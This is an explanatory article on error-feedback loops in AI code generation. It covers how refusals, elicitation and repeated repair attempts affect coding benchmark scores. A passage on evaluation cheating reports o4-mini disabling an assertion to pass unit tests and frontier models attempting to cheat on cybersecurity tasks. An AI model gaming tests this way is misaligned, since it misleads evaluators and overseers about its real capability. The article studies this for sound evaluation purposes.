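# Error-feedback loops in AI code generation, and what refusals and failed attempts hide about a model's capability

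## What a coding test measures, and what refusal and elicitation mean

Evaluators measure how well a language model writes software by giving it programming tasks, running the programs it produces and counting how many work. The score depends on both the model and how the evaluator ran the test. In an error-feedback loop, the model sees the error its program caused and tries again, and it often solves a task it failed at first. A model may also refuse a task, which lowers the score even though the evaluator hasn't learned whether the model could do it. A low score can therefore result from limited ability, the test procedure or refusals, and people who use scores to judge what a model can do need to know which.

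Take a small task from HumanEval, a set of Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues released with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The model must write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the function should pick out 5 and 7 and return 12. Suppose an evaluator sets this task three times. Once, the model writes a correct function, which returns 12. Once, it counts positions from one, so that its function looks at 8 and 1 and returns 1. And once it writes no function at all and replies that it will not help. (A model has no reason to refuse to add up a list, but refusals do occur on tasks that touch on hacking or biology.)

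The plain pass rate, successes divided by attempts, is one third. The attempt that miscounted positions and the refusal both count as zero, so a reader can't tell them apart from the pass rate.

### What the evaluator runs

A unit test is a few lines of code that check whether a function works by calling it with a known input and comparing the result with the right answer. HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Chen and colleagues preferred running the programs to comparing their text with a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job. When they tried the comparison with BLEU, a text-similarity score, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

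When a program fails, the computer usually produces an error message. If the program crashes, the message gives the kind of error and the line where it happened. If the program runs but returns the wrong value, the test reports a failed check, and a helpful test also prints the returned and expected values, such as 1 and 12. A programmer would probably find the mistake from this information in under a minute, but the model never receives it in a single-attempt test.

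A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of grading the answers. In HumanEval, the model writes single functions. In SWE-bench Verified, a later benchmark, it fixes real past bugs in open-source libraries, which requires reading files, editing them and running code. A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators put it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, returns their output and determines when a run ends. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

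Each run also has a token budget, which caps how many tokens, or word fragments, the model may read and write. A run that hits the cap can score zero even if the model was one edit away from a working repair. The glossary of *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the gain in score from a larger budget or longer reasoning "inference scaling". The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

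The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on one attempt. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested in 2021, scored 28.8% on HumanEval. When they drew 100 attempts per task and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed (pass@k, with k = 100), the score rose to 70.2%. Current models are far better, but the gap between these two scores came entirely from the number of attempts.

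### Can it, will it, and how often?

Capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, even if it doesn't do it when first asked. Willingness is whether it will try, and reliability is how often it succeeds when it tries.

A model's reliability can vary widely between tasks in the same benchmark. Codex had a 17% chance of passing the odd-numbers task on any single attempt. Its chance was 90% for a function that adds one to every number in a list, and 0.5% for one that unscrambles a string encoded in groups of three characters. One attempt at each would most likely have produced one pass and two failures, though Codex could solve all three.

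Whether one success in two hundred attempts counts as a capability is debatable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum success rate for calling a task reliably solvable, to exclude "lucky guesses". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) goes further and defines capability as a consistent pattern across a group of similar tasks, so a single result can neither establish a capability nor rule it out. These definitions suit people who want to train a model or rely on it every day. They suit risk assessment less well, because someone who can check each attempt automatically can discard 199 failures and keep the one program that works.

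Willingness is harder to measure. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, contrasts capabilities, as "skills", with "propensities", but admits that it has no precise way to separate the two. In practice, evaluators look for the difference in transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did in each run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined transcripts of 6,390 runs on 71 cybersecurity tasks, using agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* notes that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why, and that refusals or trouble with tools "may not indicate capability limitations".

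Evaluators have no settled way to count refusals when they compute a pass rate. In the odd-numbers example, counting the refusal as a failure gives one pass in three, and leaving it out gives one in two. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), on security agents, counts refused attempts as failures in pass@1 for one of its benchmarks and reports the refusal rate beside it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), on biosecurity, removes refused runs before it computes the pass rate. Five of the seven academic studies that *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) adapted don't mention refusals. That paper also gives a useful way to choose between the two methods. Scoring each refusal as zero describes the model as deployed, while leaving refusals out describes how it performs when it attempts the task.

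A company buying a coding assistant wants to know how the deployed model performs, so it makes sense to score a refused task as zero, since the task wasn't done. But that score is misleading for someone asking whether a model could help with an attack, because the model may be able to do a task it refuses.

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A pass is close to direct evidence of a capability. The program ran and returned 12, so the model can produce such a program. A failure is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because it could also result from bad luck in that attempt, ambiguous instructions, a grader that misread the answer's format, a broken tool, a small budget or a refusal. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about whether language models have minds, argues that one may infer that a capability is missing only if there is no equally good explanation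 of the failure that is compatible with the model having it. Its example is the trouble that language models have had with the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. The paper compares this to a limit of perception and draws no strong conclusion from it about the model's ability to think.

Repeated failure is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out a low success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* points out that if a model fails a task 128 times out of 128, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 128, or 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Codex's 0.5% chance on the string-unscrambling task is well within that range, and at that rate 128 independent attempts would all fail slightly more than half the time. The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test, so 128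 failures without tools are weak evidence of how the same model would do with a Python interpreter. If the model refused all 128 times, the results would put no upper limit on its ability.

A model's own claim that a step is impossible doesn't prove that the model can't do it either. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) examines agents on long tasks that involve exploiting software vulnerabilities, in runs where the model periodically summarised its progress. Some summaries declared a particular step impossible, but in 61 cases the agent achieved the step later in the same run. This happened in 10.6% of such cases for a DeepSeek model and 13.7% for a MiMo model. The declarations were still somewhat informative, since the rates were about twice as high, at 21.8% and 28.7%, in runs without one.

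For these reasons, a score is usually a lower bound on capability, meaning the model can do at least this much. It is not a lower bound when a model passes without doing the task. The instructions for the odd-numbers function include three worked examples, with the answers 12, 9 and 0. If the unit tests used only those three lists, a program that stored the three answers would pass but be useless on any other list.

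*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses "evaluation cheating" to mean exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. CAISI searched its old transcripts for examples. In one, from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion (a check built into the code) fail when certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but the model disabled the assertion, and the unit tests passed. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks by fitting its code to the tests in ways like this, and found no instance among the four other models it checked. Cheating was more common on an internal cybersecurity benchmark, where at least 4.8% of logs contained a success that came from it.

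Models try to cheat far more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. A score is less reliable as a lower bound on a model's capability if the evaluator does not read transcripts.

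A wrong program can also pass thin tests without exploiting them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) presents a larger set of tests for the HumanEval problems, which lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3%. Some of the programs that had passed the original tests contained ordinary mistakes.

### Elicitation

If a score shows only part of what a model can do, an evaluator can try to bring out more. This work is elicitation, and testing a model in a way that leaves part of its capability unseen is under-elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025 along with a checklist for running them, describes such experiments as a way to "unlock or enhance" abilities that are latent in a model after its training. AISI lists these techniques:

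- prompts that encourage the model to plan, or to break a task into parts
- external tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access
- several candidate answers, from which the evaluator keeps the best
- an agent scaffold, which leads the model through repeated refinement of an answer or through a series of decisions
- several copies of the model that criticise or debate one another's work

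The error-feedback loop belongs under the agent scaffold and is a clear example of what AISI calls "iterative response refinement". It also needs tools to run the code and return any errors. Resampling, which means drawing new attempts without showing the model its earlier errors, belongs with the candidate answers. Further training can also serve as elicitation, and *The Elicitation Game* compares it with prompting.

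AISI refers to research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If that holds for a given benchmark, an evaluator who skips elicitation is in effect scoring a model trained with a fraction of the compute. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes brought out latent abilities long after a model's first release.

More elicitation is not always better, however. The International Network's guide recommends enough to suit the question, which may not require reaching the model's upper limit. A test of a customer-service tool, for example, should resemble customer service. The guide also warns that an evaluator who adjusts prompts on the same tasks used for the final score may end up with prompts that work only on those tasks, so it recommends tuning on one set of tasks and reporting results on another.

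Under-elicitation is the more worrying error for dangerous abilities, because developers partly base a model's safeguards on evaluation results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company treats all three models in the family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, that none reaches the High threshold in AI self-improvement, and that it adapted the safeguards to each model's capability profile. A finding that a model falls short of a threshold can therefore lead to lighter safeguards, which are too weak if the model fell short because of a poor scaffold or a small budget.

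A low score caused by refusals is different, because refusing is itself a protection. But that protection works only if the model refuses every time, for every user, whereas a model that lacks the dangerous ability needs no such safeguard. A regulator who sees only a score of zero can't tell whether the model was unable to do the task or refused it.

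## How an error-feedback loop works

An error-feedback loop changes only the model's input from round to round, not the model itself. After a failure, the next prompt also includes the failed program and a report of what went wrong.

### The steps

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, ran a very plain version of the loop on seven models. In pseudocode it looks like this:

```
code   = extract(model(problem))
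result = run(code, tests)
rounds = 0

while result is a failure and rounds < limit:
    prompt = problem + code + result.error + request for a correction
    code   = extract(model(prompt))
    result = run(code, tests)
    rounds = rounds + 1

return code, result
```

Arimbur set the limit at four repair rounds, which gives the model five attempts in all. The repair step also fits in one line of notation:

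```
c_i = M(p, c_{i-1}, e_{i-1})
```

Here `p` is the problem description and `M` is the model. `c_i` is the program the model wrote after `i` repair rounds, so `c_0 = M(p)` is the first attempt, made without feedback. `e_{i-1}` is the error from running the previous program, `c_{i-1}`. The loop stops when some `c_i` passes every test or `i` reaches the limit.

The extraction step can distort a score. Models often surround their code with explanations, so Arimbur's software strips out any reasoning text, takes the code from its marked block and adds the function's opening line if the model left it out. When extraction goes wrong, a working program can fail with a syntax error that the model didn't make. When Qwen3 32B ran with its reasoning mode on, long reasoning traces leaked into the code, and its first-attempt score on HumanEval was 75.0%, compared with 87.8% with the mode off. The loop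 then added 14.0 points with reasoning on and 4.9 with it off. Part of a measured gain from repair can therefore come from fixing errors that the evaluator's software introduced.

The code runs in an isolated process so that a faulty program can't harm the machine. It also has a time limit, because a program stuck in an endless loop would otherwise run forever. Arimbur allowed 15 seconds per test. A timeout goes back to the model like any other error.

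### One repair, start to finish

The odd-numbers task from HumanEval shows what the model has to do with an error. Suppose the model miscounts the positions and writes this:

```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[i] % 2 == 1:
            total += lst[i]
    return total
```

The function starts at position 1 instead of 0, so the test fails and reports:

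```
AssertionError: solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) returned 1, expected 12
```

The evaluator's software now assembles a repair prompt from the problem, the failed program and the error:

```
PROBLEM
Write solution(lst), which returns the sum of the odd numbers
in even positions of a list of whole numbers.

PREVIOUS ATTEMPT
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[i] % 2 == 1:
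            total += lst[i]
    return total

ERROR
AssertionError: solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) returned 1, expected 12

Correct the function. Return only the code.
```

Nothing in this prompt mentions where the fault is. Every line ran without crashing, so Python had no faulty line to point to. The model has to notice that 12 is 5 plus 7, that these numbers sit in positions 0 and 2, and that its own loop began at 1. The repair is a single character:

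```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(0, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[i] % 2 == 1:
            total += lst[i]
    return total
```

This version returns 12 and the loop stops. It would also have stopped for a worse repair, because the loop can only correct mistakes that its tests reveal. For example, a function that adds the first and third numbers also returns 12 for this list, but it returns 6 instead of 9 for a list of five threes.

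### What to tell the model about the failure

The evaluator chooses how much the message contains. For the faulty function above, the main options look like this:

| Feedback | What the model would receive | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness feedback | The function is wrong. | The test result |
| Raw error or test output | For 5, 8, 7, 1 it returned 1; expected 12. | Python and the test |
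| Written explanation | The loop starts at position 1, so it checks the second and fourth numbers. | A model |
| Trace | i = 1, value 8, total 0; then i = 3, value 1, total 1. | A tool that records the run, or a model imagining it |

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared all four. Much of the later work grew out of its method, Self-Debugging. Earlier researchers had usually trained a separate model to repair code, but Self-Debugging needed no training. The prompt contained a few worked examples of debugging, and the same model wrote the program, explained it and fixed it. The team likened this to "rubber duck debugging", in which programmers explain their code line by line to a toy duck until they see the mistake. They allowed up to ten rounds, but most successful repairs took three or fewer.

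One example in the version that Chen, Lin and colleagues published in 2024 is the translation of a C++ function into Python. In C++, dividing one whole number by another drops the remainder, so 9 divided by 5 gives 1. The model's translation used `/`, Python's ordinary division sign, and returned 1.8. Correctness feedback indicates only that the two programs behave differently. The test output also shows that the function returned 1.8 for an input of 9 when it should have returned 1, which is a strong hint that the division is wrong. The fix was to replace `/` with `//`, which drops the remainder.

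On this translation task, GPT-4 passed 77.3% of problems before any repair, 80.9% with correctness feedback and 88.8% with the test output. Adding an explanation to the test output raised the pass rate to 90.4%. Details mattered much less on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, where correctness feedback alone took GPT-4 from 72.8% to 78.8% and the test output added only 1.8 points. Later experiments on small models had mixed results on whether details help at all. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found no measurable difference between real test output and a bare notice of failure. However, İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found that facts from the test run did help a model that was given its own failed code.

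Even correctness feedback depends on running the code to establish whether the program is wrong. When Chen, Lin and colleagues removed execution on MBPP and had Codex judge its own work, its score with the simplest form of feedback fell from 61.4% to 57.6%. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reaches the same conclusion and reports that nearly all new systems now base their criticism on an outside signal such as a test, a solver or a search result.

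The model can also explain the error during the repair. Arimbur tried three repair prompts. The first gave only the error, the second asked for a one- or two-sentence explanation before the fix, and the third asked the model to reason through what the error meant, what caused it and how to fix it. The third did best on every model. For Llama 3.3 70B, two repair rounds added 12.2 points with the third prompt and 6.7 with the first. The size of that difference is uncertain, because the same model's first-attempt score, which the repair prompt can't affect, varied between 81.1% and 84.1% from run to run.

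A trace can be a record of the values that variables actually took, or a model's prediction of what the program would do. In Self-Debugging, the model wrote the trace itself by predicting the effect of each line, so the trace could be wrong in the same way as the program. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) takes prediction further by training a model to predict its program's output and using that prediction as feedback. Because the predictions may be poor at the start of training, the model first receives real outputs.

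### One attempt, the whole history or a tree

In Arimbur's equation, each prompt contains only the model's latest program and the latest error. This keeps the prompt short, but the loop can get stuck at temperature zero, the setting Arimbur used, where a model always picks its most likely next word. If the model returns the same faulty program twice, the error and the next prompt will also be the same. The next answer will be the same too, barring small variations in how the provider runs the model, and the loop will repeat until it reaches the limit.

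Keeping every earlier attempt in the prompt avoids this exact repetition, because the prompt grows each time, and shows the model which ideas have already failed. It also uses more tokens and puts more wrong code in the prompt. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) kept the whole history and still found that ordinary Llama models often returned the same program, even when the prompt included the error.

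Including even one failed attempt in the prompt makes a model more likely to repeat its old answer. Verma measured how alike successive programs were, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters at a higher temperature, which allows more varied answers. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when the prompt contained only the original problem. A near-copy is useful when the fault is a single character, as in the odd-numbers function, but not when the whole approach is wrong.

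Evaluators can guard against that by branching, which means asking for several repairs of each failed program and then choosing which to develop. In a chain, by contrast, each program replaces the last. With three repairs per failure, two rounds of branching produce up to 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 programs, compared with three in a chain, so a branching loop needs a rule for choosing what to try next. Chen, Wang and Qu describe systems that score each draft and expand the promising ones. Arimbur describes REx, a method from Tang and colleagues that decides at each step whether to repair an existing program or start afresh, depending on what has worked so far. Self-Debugging used a simpler approach in some experiments, where the team generated several first programs, ran them all, and repaired only one that gave the most common result.

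### Where the tests come from

The feedback is only as reliable as the tests that produce it. Arimbur used the scoring tests for feedback, so the loop stopped as soon as the program passed them. This gives the model the most reliable feedback available, but readers need to know about it before comparing the score with one from a test that gave the model no such feedback.

A common alternative is to show some tests and hide the rest. Each MBPP problem has three tests, and Chen, Lin and colleagues put one in the problem description and kept two for the final score. Gehring and colleagues did the same with CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems with public and private tests. They mainly wanted to stop the model from copying expected answers out of the feedback, since a program that did so would fail the private tests. But the loop ends once the visible tests pass, so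 any fault that only the hidden tests would catch stays in the program.

In everyday software work, new code may not have any tests yet, but the model can write its own. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), Chen, Tao and colleagues studied how well this works. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write ten tests for each problem from its description, then use the test results to repair their programs.

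On HumanEval, two rounds of repair with the benchmark's tests raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 94.5% to 97.6%. Repair with tests the model wrote itself lowered its score from 94.5% to 87.2%. All four models ended below their starting scores on HumanEval when they used their own tests, whether the feedback was only a verdict or also included details of the failure.

The problem was the expected answers. To write a test, a model has to work out what a correct program would return, which can be as hard as writing the program. Individually, 77% to 90% of the expected answers were right, but only 44% to 59% of the ten-test sets were entirely correct. When GPT-4o wrote twenty tests per HumanEval problem instead of ten, the share of entirely correct sets fell from 59% to 48%.

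A wrong test does harm when it rejects a correct program, which the loop then sends for repair. In published results, GPT-4o's first programs were right on 92.1% of HumanEval problems, so 7.9% were wrong, while 40.9% of its test sets contained a mistake. Even if every wrong program had been paired with a faulty test set, faulty sets would still have rejected correct programs on another 33% of problems. At least four in five of the programs sent for repair would therefore have been correct. (With the stricter HumanEval+ tests, which 87.8% of the programs passed, it's about seven in ten.) For the loop to raise accuracy, the model would have to recognise most of these errors as false and leave its code alone.

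An error-feedback loop can break correct code when the test is wrong. One HumanEval task asks for the last position at which a number in a list is smaller than the number before it. GPT-4o solved it correctly, then wrote a test that expected 1 where the right answer was 4. When its function failed the test, the model reinterpreted the task to match the test and broke the function.

A failed test is better evidence of a real fault on harder problems, because the model's first program is more often wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, GPT-4o rose from 46.0% to 49.3% after one round of feedback that showed only whether its program had passed tests the model wrote itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still fell from 55.8% to 49.3% after two rounds with full details of the test results.

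Self-written tests can also let a faulty program pass. A model that counts positions from one when it writes the odd-numbers function may make the same mistake in the test and set the expected answer to 1. The program then passes and the loop stops. Chen, Wang and Qu mention a system called CoSPlay that tries to deal with such shared mistakes by revising the programs and tests together.

Chen, Tao and colleagues got better results by ignoring the expected answers. They ran the program on the model's test inputs, recorded the variables before and after each block of code, and asked the model to judge from this trace whether the program did what the task required. In the example above, GPT-4o kept its correct function. All four models improved on LiveCodeBench after two rounds, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Using the trace removes the misleading verdict, but the model still has to find the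 fault itself.

### Training models to use the feedback

Prompting a model to debug is limited by how well the model already interprets errors, so researchers began to train that skill directly. In the master's thesis *Dr. Boot*, van der Vleuten (2023) fine-tuned a small model on its own successful programs, including ones it had repaired after seeing Python interpreter messages. This training also improved the model's first attempts. At test time, however, repairing programs was probably no better than sampling the same number of new ones. Olausson and colleagues had also raised this doubt about larger models in 2023.

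Gehring and colleagues, at Meta, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Their method is called RLEF, for reinforcement learning from execution feedback. The model gets up to three attempts at a problem and sees the public test results after each failure. At the end it earns +1 if its final program passes all the tests, public and private, and −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code costs 0.2 points. The full reward is

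```
R = r - β log(π / ρ)
```

where `r` is the score just described, `π` is the probability that the model in training gives to its response, `ρ` is the probability that the original model would have given to it, and `β` sets how heavily to penalise the difference. The last term stops the model from drifting too far from where it started.

With up to three attempts per problem, RLEF raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on the CodeContests test set from 27.5% to 40.1%. To test whether the model was using the error messages or just making more varied guesses, the team replaced the real feedback with output from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. Repairs succeeded much less often, so the content of the messages mattered. But when the team counted a problem as solved if any of ten runs succeeded, the false feedback lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that varied guessing accounted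 for part of the gain.

Several groups have since changed parts of this method. *MURPHY* (2025) describes μCode, which trains the model to imitate good corrections with the help of a learned checker, and ReVeal, which trains one model to alternate between writing programs and verifying them. MURPHY itself adapts GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method for language models, to learn from failed attempts that led to a later success. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes a way to get the benefit of the loop without the loop itself. It takes a record of several rounds of repair and adds a final step in which the model answers the original question with the finished code, so that the model learns to produce such code on the first attempt.

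Training a model to use feedback can make its first attempt worse. *MusaCoder* (2026), on code for graphics processors, warns that if only the final or best attempt earns a reward, the model may learn to write a weak first draft and rely on feedback to fix it. Its training therefore ties the reward to the first attempt. RLEF's smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, shows a similar pattern. After training, its CodeContests score rose from 10.5% to 16.0% with feedback, but fell from 11.8% to 9.7% with the same number of attempts and no feedback. An evaluator who tested it only without feedback would have concluded that training had made it worse at programming.

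### Loops inside coding agents

In all these experiments, the evaluator's software ran the tests and decided when to ask for another attempt. A current coding agent does most of this itself by issuing commands. If the odd-numbers function were part of a larger project, an agent might run the project's tests, see that the function returned 1 instead of 12 in one of them, open the file, change `range(1` to `range(0`, and run the tests again before submitting its work.

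The agent therefore makes choices that the evaluator used to make. It can run existing tests or write new ones, print a variable's value to get its own trace, or abandon an approach and start over. It can also submit without testing anything. Its scaffold usually keeps earlier commands and outputs in context, and may summarise them when they grow too long. These summaries can carry mistakes forward. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, for example, agents declared steps impossible that they later achieved.

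The evaluator still decides what the agent can learn from its tools. In the main experiments of *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), agents received no unit tests. In a smaller trial, the coding agent Aider got the results of the benchmark's correct tests and could retry up to three times. After one retry, most models wrote correct and secure code for more than 90% of single-request tasks.

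A feedback loop changes what counts as a single attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent can't see the grading tests before it submits, but it may run other tests and correct its code dozens of times. Its pass@1 score therefore reflects those repairs, whereas pass@1 on HumanEval traditionally scores the model's first output without any repairs.

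## How much the loop raises scores, and which failures it recovers

On short Python problems, the plain loop from the previous section adds 5 to 30 percentage points to a model's score. Arimbur measured this range across seven models from the 2024–2025 generation. The tests ran at temperature zero on HumanEval and on 257 problems from a cleaned-up version of MBPP, with up to four repair rounds per problem.

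| Model | HumanEval, first → final (%) | MBPP, first → final (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 → 76.8 (+9.8) | 55.6 → 71.6 (+16.0) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 → 93.3 (+10.4) | 67.7 → 90.7 (+23.0) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 → 89.6 (+14.0) | 65.4 → 83.3 (+17.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 → 93.9 (+6.7) | 72.0 → 92.6 (+20.6) |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 → 92.7 (+4.9) | 70.8 → 88.3 (+17.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 → 96.3 (+9.8) | 63.8 → 93.8 (+30.0) |
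| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 → 90.2 (+17.1) | 66.5 → 92.2 (+25.7) |

(The gains come from problem counts, so some differ by 0.1 from the rounded scores.)

The number of points a model gains is a poor measure of how well it repairs code, because the gain also depends on how many failures it had to fix. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gained 9.8 points on HumanEval, or 16 problems, but Llama started with 54 failures and Flash with 22, so Llama fixed 30% of its failures and Flash fixed 73%. A model with a low first score can still be good at repair. On *Asuka-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of vaguely worded coding requests, Kimi-K2.6 passed 44.3% of tasks in the first round and fixed 66.0% of the rest in the second. Several models with better first rounds fixed a smaller share, though they had fewer failures left and those may have been harder.

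Most of the gain comes from the first few repairs. In Arimbur's experiment, the first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total gain, depending on the model and benchmark. Flash went from 86.6% to 95.7% on HumanEval after one repair, and the other three rounds recovered only one more problem. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested up to ten repairs with Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-4o-mini on code generation, test writing and translation between programming languages. Most of the improvement came from the first three or four repairs, and the gains were close to zero soon after the fifth to seventh.

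The repair prompt that asked for reasoning about the error helped the smallest model least. Over two rounds on HumanEval, it added 1.8 points more than the plain prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.6 more for Qwen3 32B and 5.5 more for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 reached 97.0% in two rounds with the reasoning prompt, compared with 92.7% in four rounds with the plain one. Its first attempts also scored 1.8 points higher in the reasoning run, so the prompt doesn't account for the whole difference. The table uses the plain prompt, so it probably understates what the stronger models could have gained.

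### Facts that were missing from the question

Every model gained more on MBPP than on HumanEval. Arimbur suggests that this is because first scores were lower on MBPP, which left more room to improve, and because its problems are shorter, which may make mistakes easier to find. Incomplete problem descriptions are a third likely reason. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), which introduced MBPP, notes that many of the original problems leave out details that appear only in the tests. One asks for a function that counts "the most common words in a dictionary", but the tests require exactly four words, in descending order of frequency. A model can't infer this from the description, so the error message from a failed test supplies part of the specification as well as showing that the code is wrong.

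Kiecker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by running the repair tool OpenCodeInterpreter on two versions of MBPP, one with the tests in the first prompt and one without. The first repair raised the share of completed tasks by 4.6% of its previous value when the prompt included the tests, and by 871%, or almost tenfold, when it didn't. The two versions behaved much alike in later rounds. The effect must be far smaller in Arimbur's experiment, where models solved 56% to 72% of the MBPP problems on the first try, but it probably explains some of the difference between the benchmarks.

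In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) cut each problem down to a one-sentence summary and had a second model, which could see the full problem and a correct solution, play a user who comments on the code. On APPS, a set of programming problems, ten models passed an average of 33.5% of test cases when given the full question once. Given the summary, they passed 3.4% with only their own criticism and 42.8% with the simulated user's suggested code changes. Some models also moved by as many as four places in the ranking on LiveCodeBench. Gains like these confirm that a model can write the program once it knows what to write, but they are weaker evidence that it can find its own mistakes.

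### Which errors the model repairs

An error message is most useful when it identifies the fault. Suppose `total` were misspelled as `totl` in the odd-numbers function. Python would stop with `NameError: name 'totl' is not defined`, and the repair would be obvious. Arimbur's models repaired about 77% of name errors on HumanEval and about 66% of syntax errors, some of which came from larger problems such as an unfinished function.

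Models repaired only about 45% of programs that ran but returned the wrong output. These programs don't trigger a Python error that identifies a faulty line. The feedback contains at most an input, the wrong answer and the right one, and the model has to use those to find the mistake in its reasoning. Wrong outputs were also the most common failure for all seven models, so the errors they fix most easily are less common. On MBPP the repair rate for wrong outputs was higher, about 63%. Arimbur attributes this to the shorter problems, although missing details in the questions could have the same effect.

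Harder problems show the same order. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave four models up to ten attempts at 32 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. They counted an error as fixed if the next program passed more test cases than the last, which is a much easier standard than passing them all. By that measure, models fixed 83% of crashes in Python, about 35% of wrong answers and about 20% of programs that ran too long. The last two categories made up roughly 95% of the failures. (Some of the other categories were tiny. In Java, the models fixed four crashes out of 17.)

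Slow programs are hard to repair because they usually need a different algorithm. The feedback in these cases only told the model to reduce the running time, without giving a line number or a failing input. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the time limit on all ten attempts, although each version passed more than 99% of the test cases. On another problem, o4-mini failed on an unusual input and then on a second input. After each failure it widened the set of cases that its program considered, and its third attempt passed.

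The two reasoning models in that study, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved 52% to 60% of their wrong answers, while the other two improved 24% to 31%. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 problems in the earlier single-attempt test, but solved 68.8% of them within ten attempts at its best settings. Part of that rise is a selection effect, because Zhang and Kothari chose the problems that models had failed most often, and a second try without feedback would also have looked like progress.

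More informative feedback can recover some of the difficult errors. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, used problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad, which award partial points up to 100. On the hardest twelve, GPT-OSS-120B started from programs that averaged 12.8 points. The table gives its average best score within eight revisions:

| What the model saw before each revision | Best score |
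|---|---|
| Its previous code only | 28.5 |
| The official verdict and score as well | 35.5 |
| A second model's verdict and written diagnosis | 39.1 |

The diagnosis came from a model that Deng and colleagues had trained to find bugs by writing inputs that break a program. The diagnosis helped slightly more than the official result. But more than two thirds of the rise from 12.8 to 35.5 came in the first row's condition, where the model received no feedback. Extra attempts evidently explain much of the gain, and separating their effect from that of feedback takes a different kind of experiment.

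Test results also help more with some bugs than with others. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 repaired 67.7% of human-written bugs both with and without records of the failing tests. For faulty programs from a small Qwen model, the records raised its repair rate from 19.7% to 44.9%. For those from gpt-oss-20b, the rate rose from 17.3% to 50.4%. Error-feedback loops work on model-written code, so a benchmark of human-written bugs could greatly understate how much the feedback helps.

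### When the fault is in the test set-up

Some failures that the loop recovers come from problems extracting the code from the model's response, rather than from errors in the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, rising 17.1 points from an initial score of 73.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller and cheaper model, started at 86.6%. Arimbur attributes Pro's low initial score partly to its reasoning text, which sometimes interfered with code extraction, as Qwen3's did. After such an error, the model can pass by rewriting the same function in a form that the software can extract.

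Such a pass is good evidence that Pro can write the function, so the final score is closer to Pro's capability than the first score. But the 17.1 points don't measure how well Pro debugs, or show how it would have compared with Flash if the software had worked.

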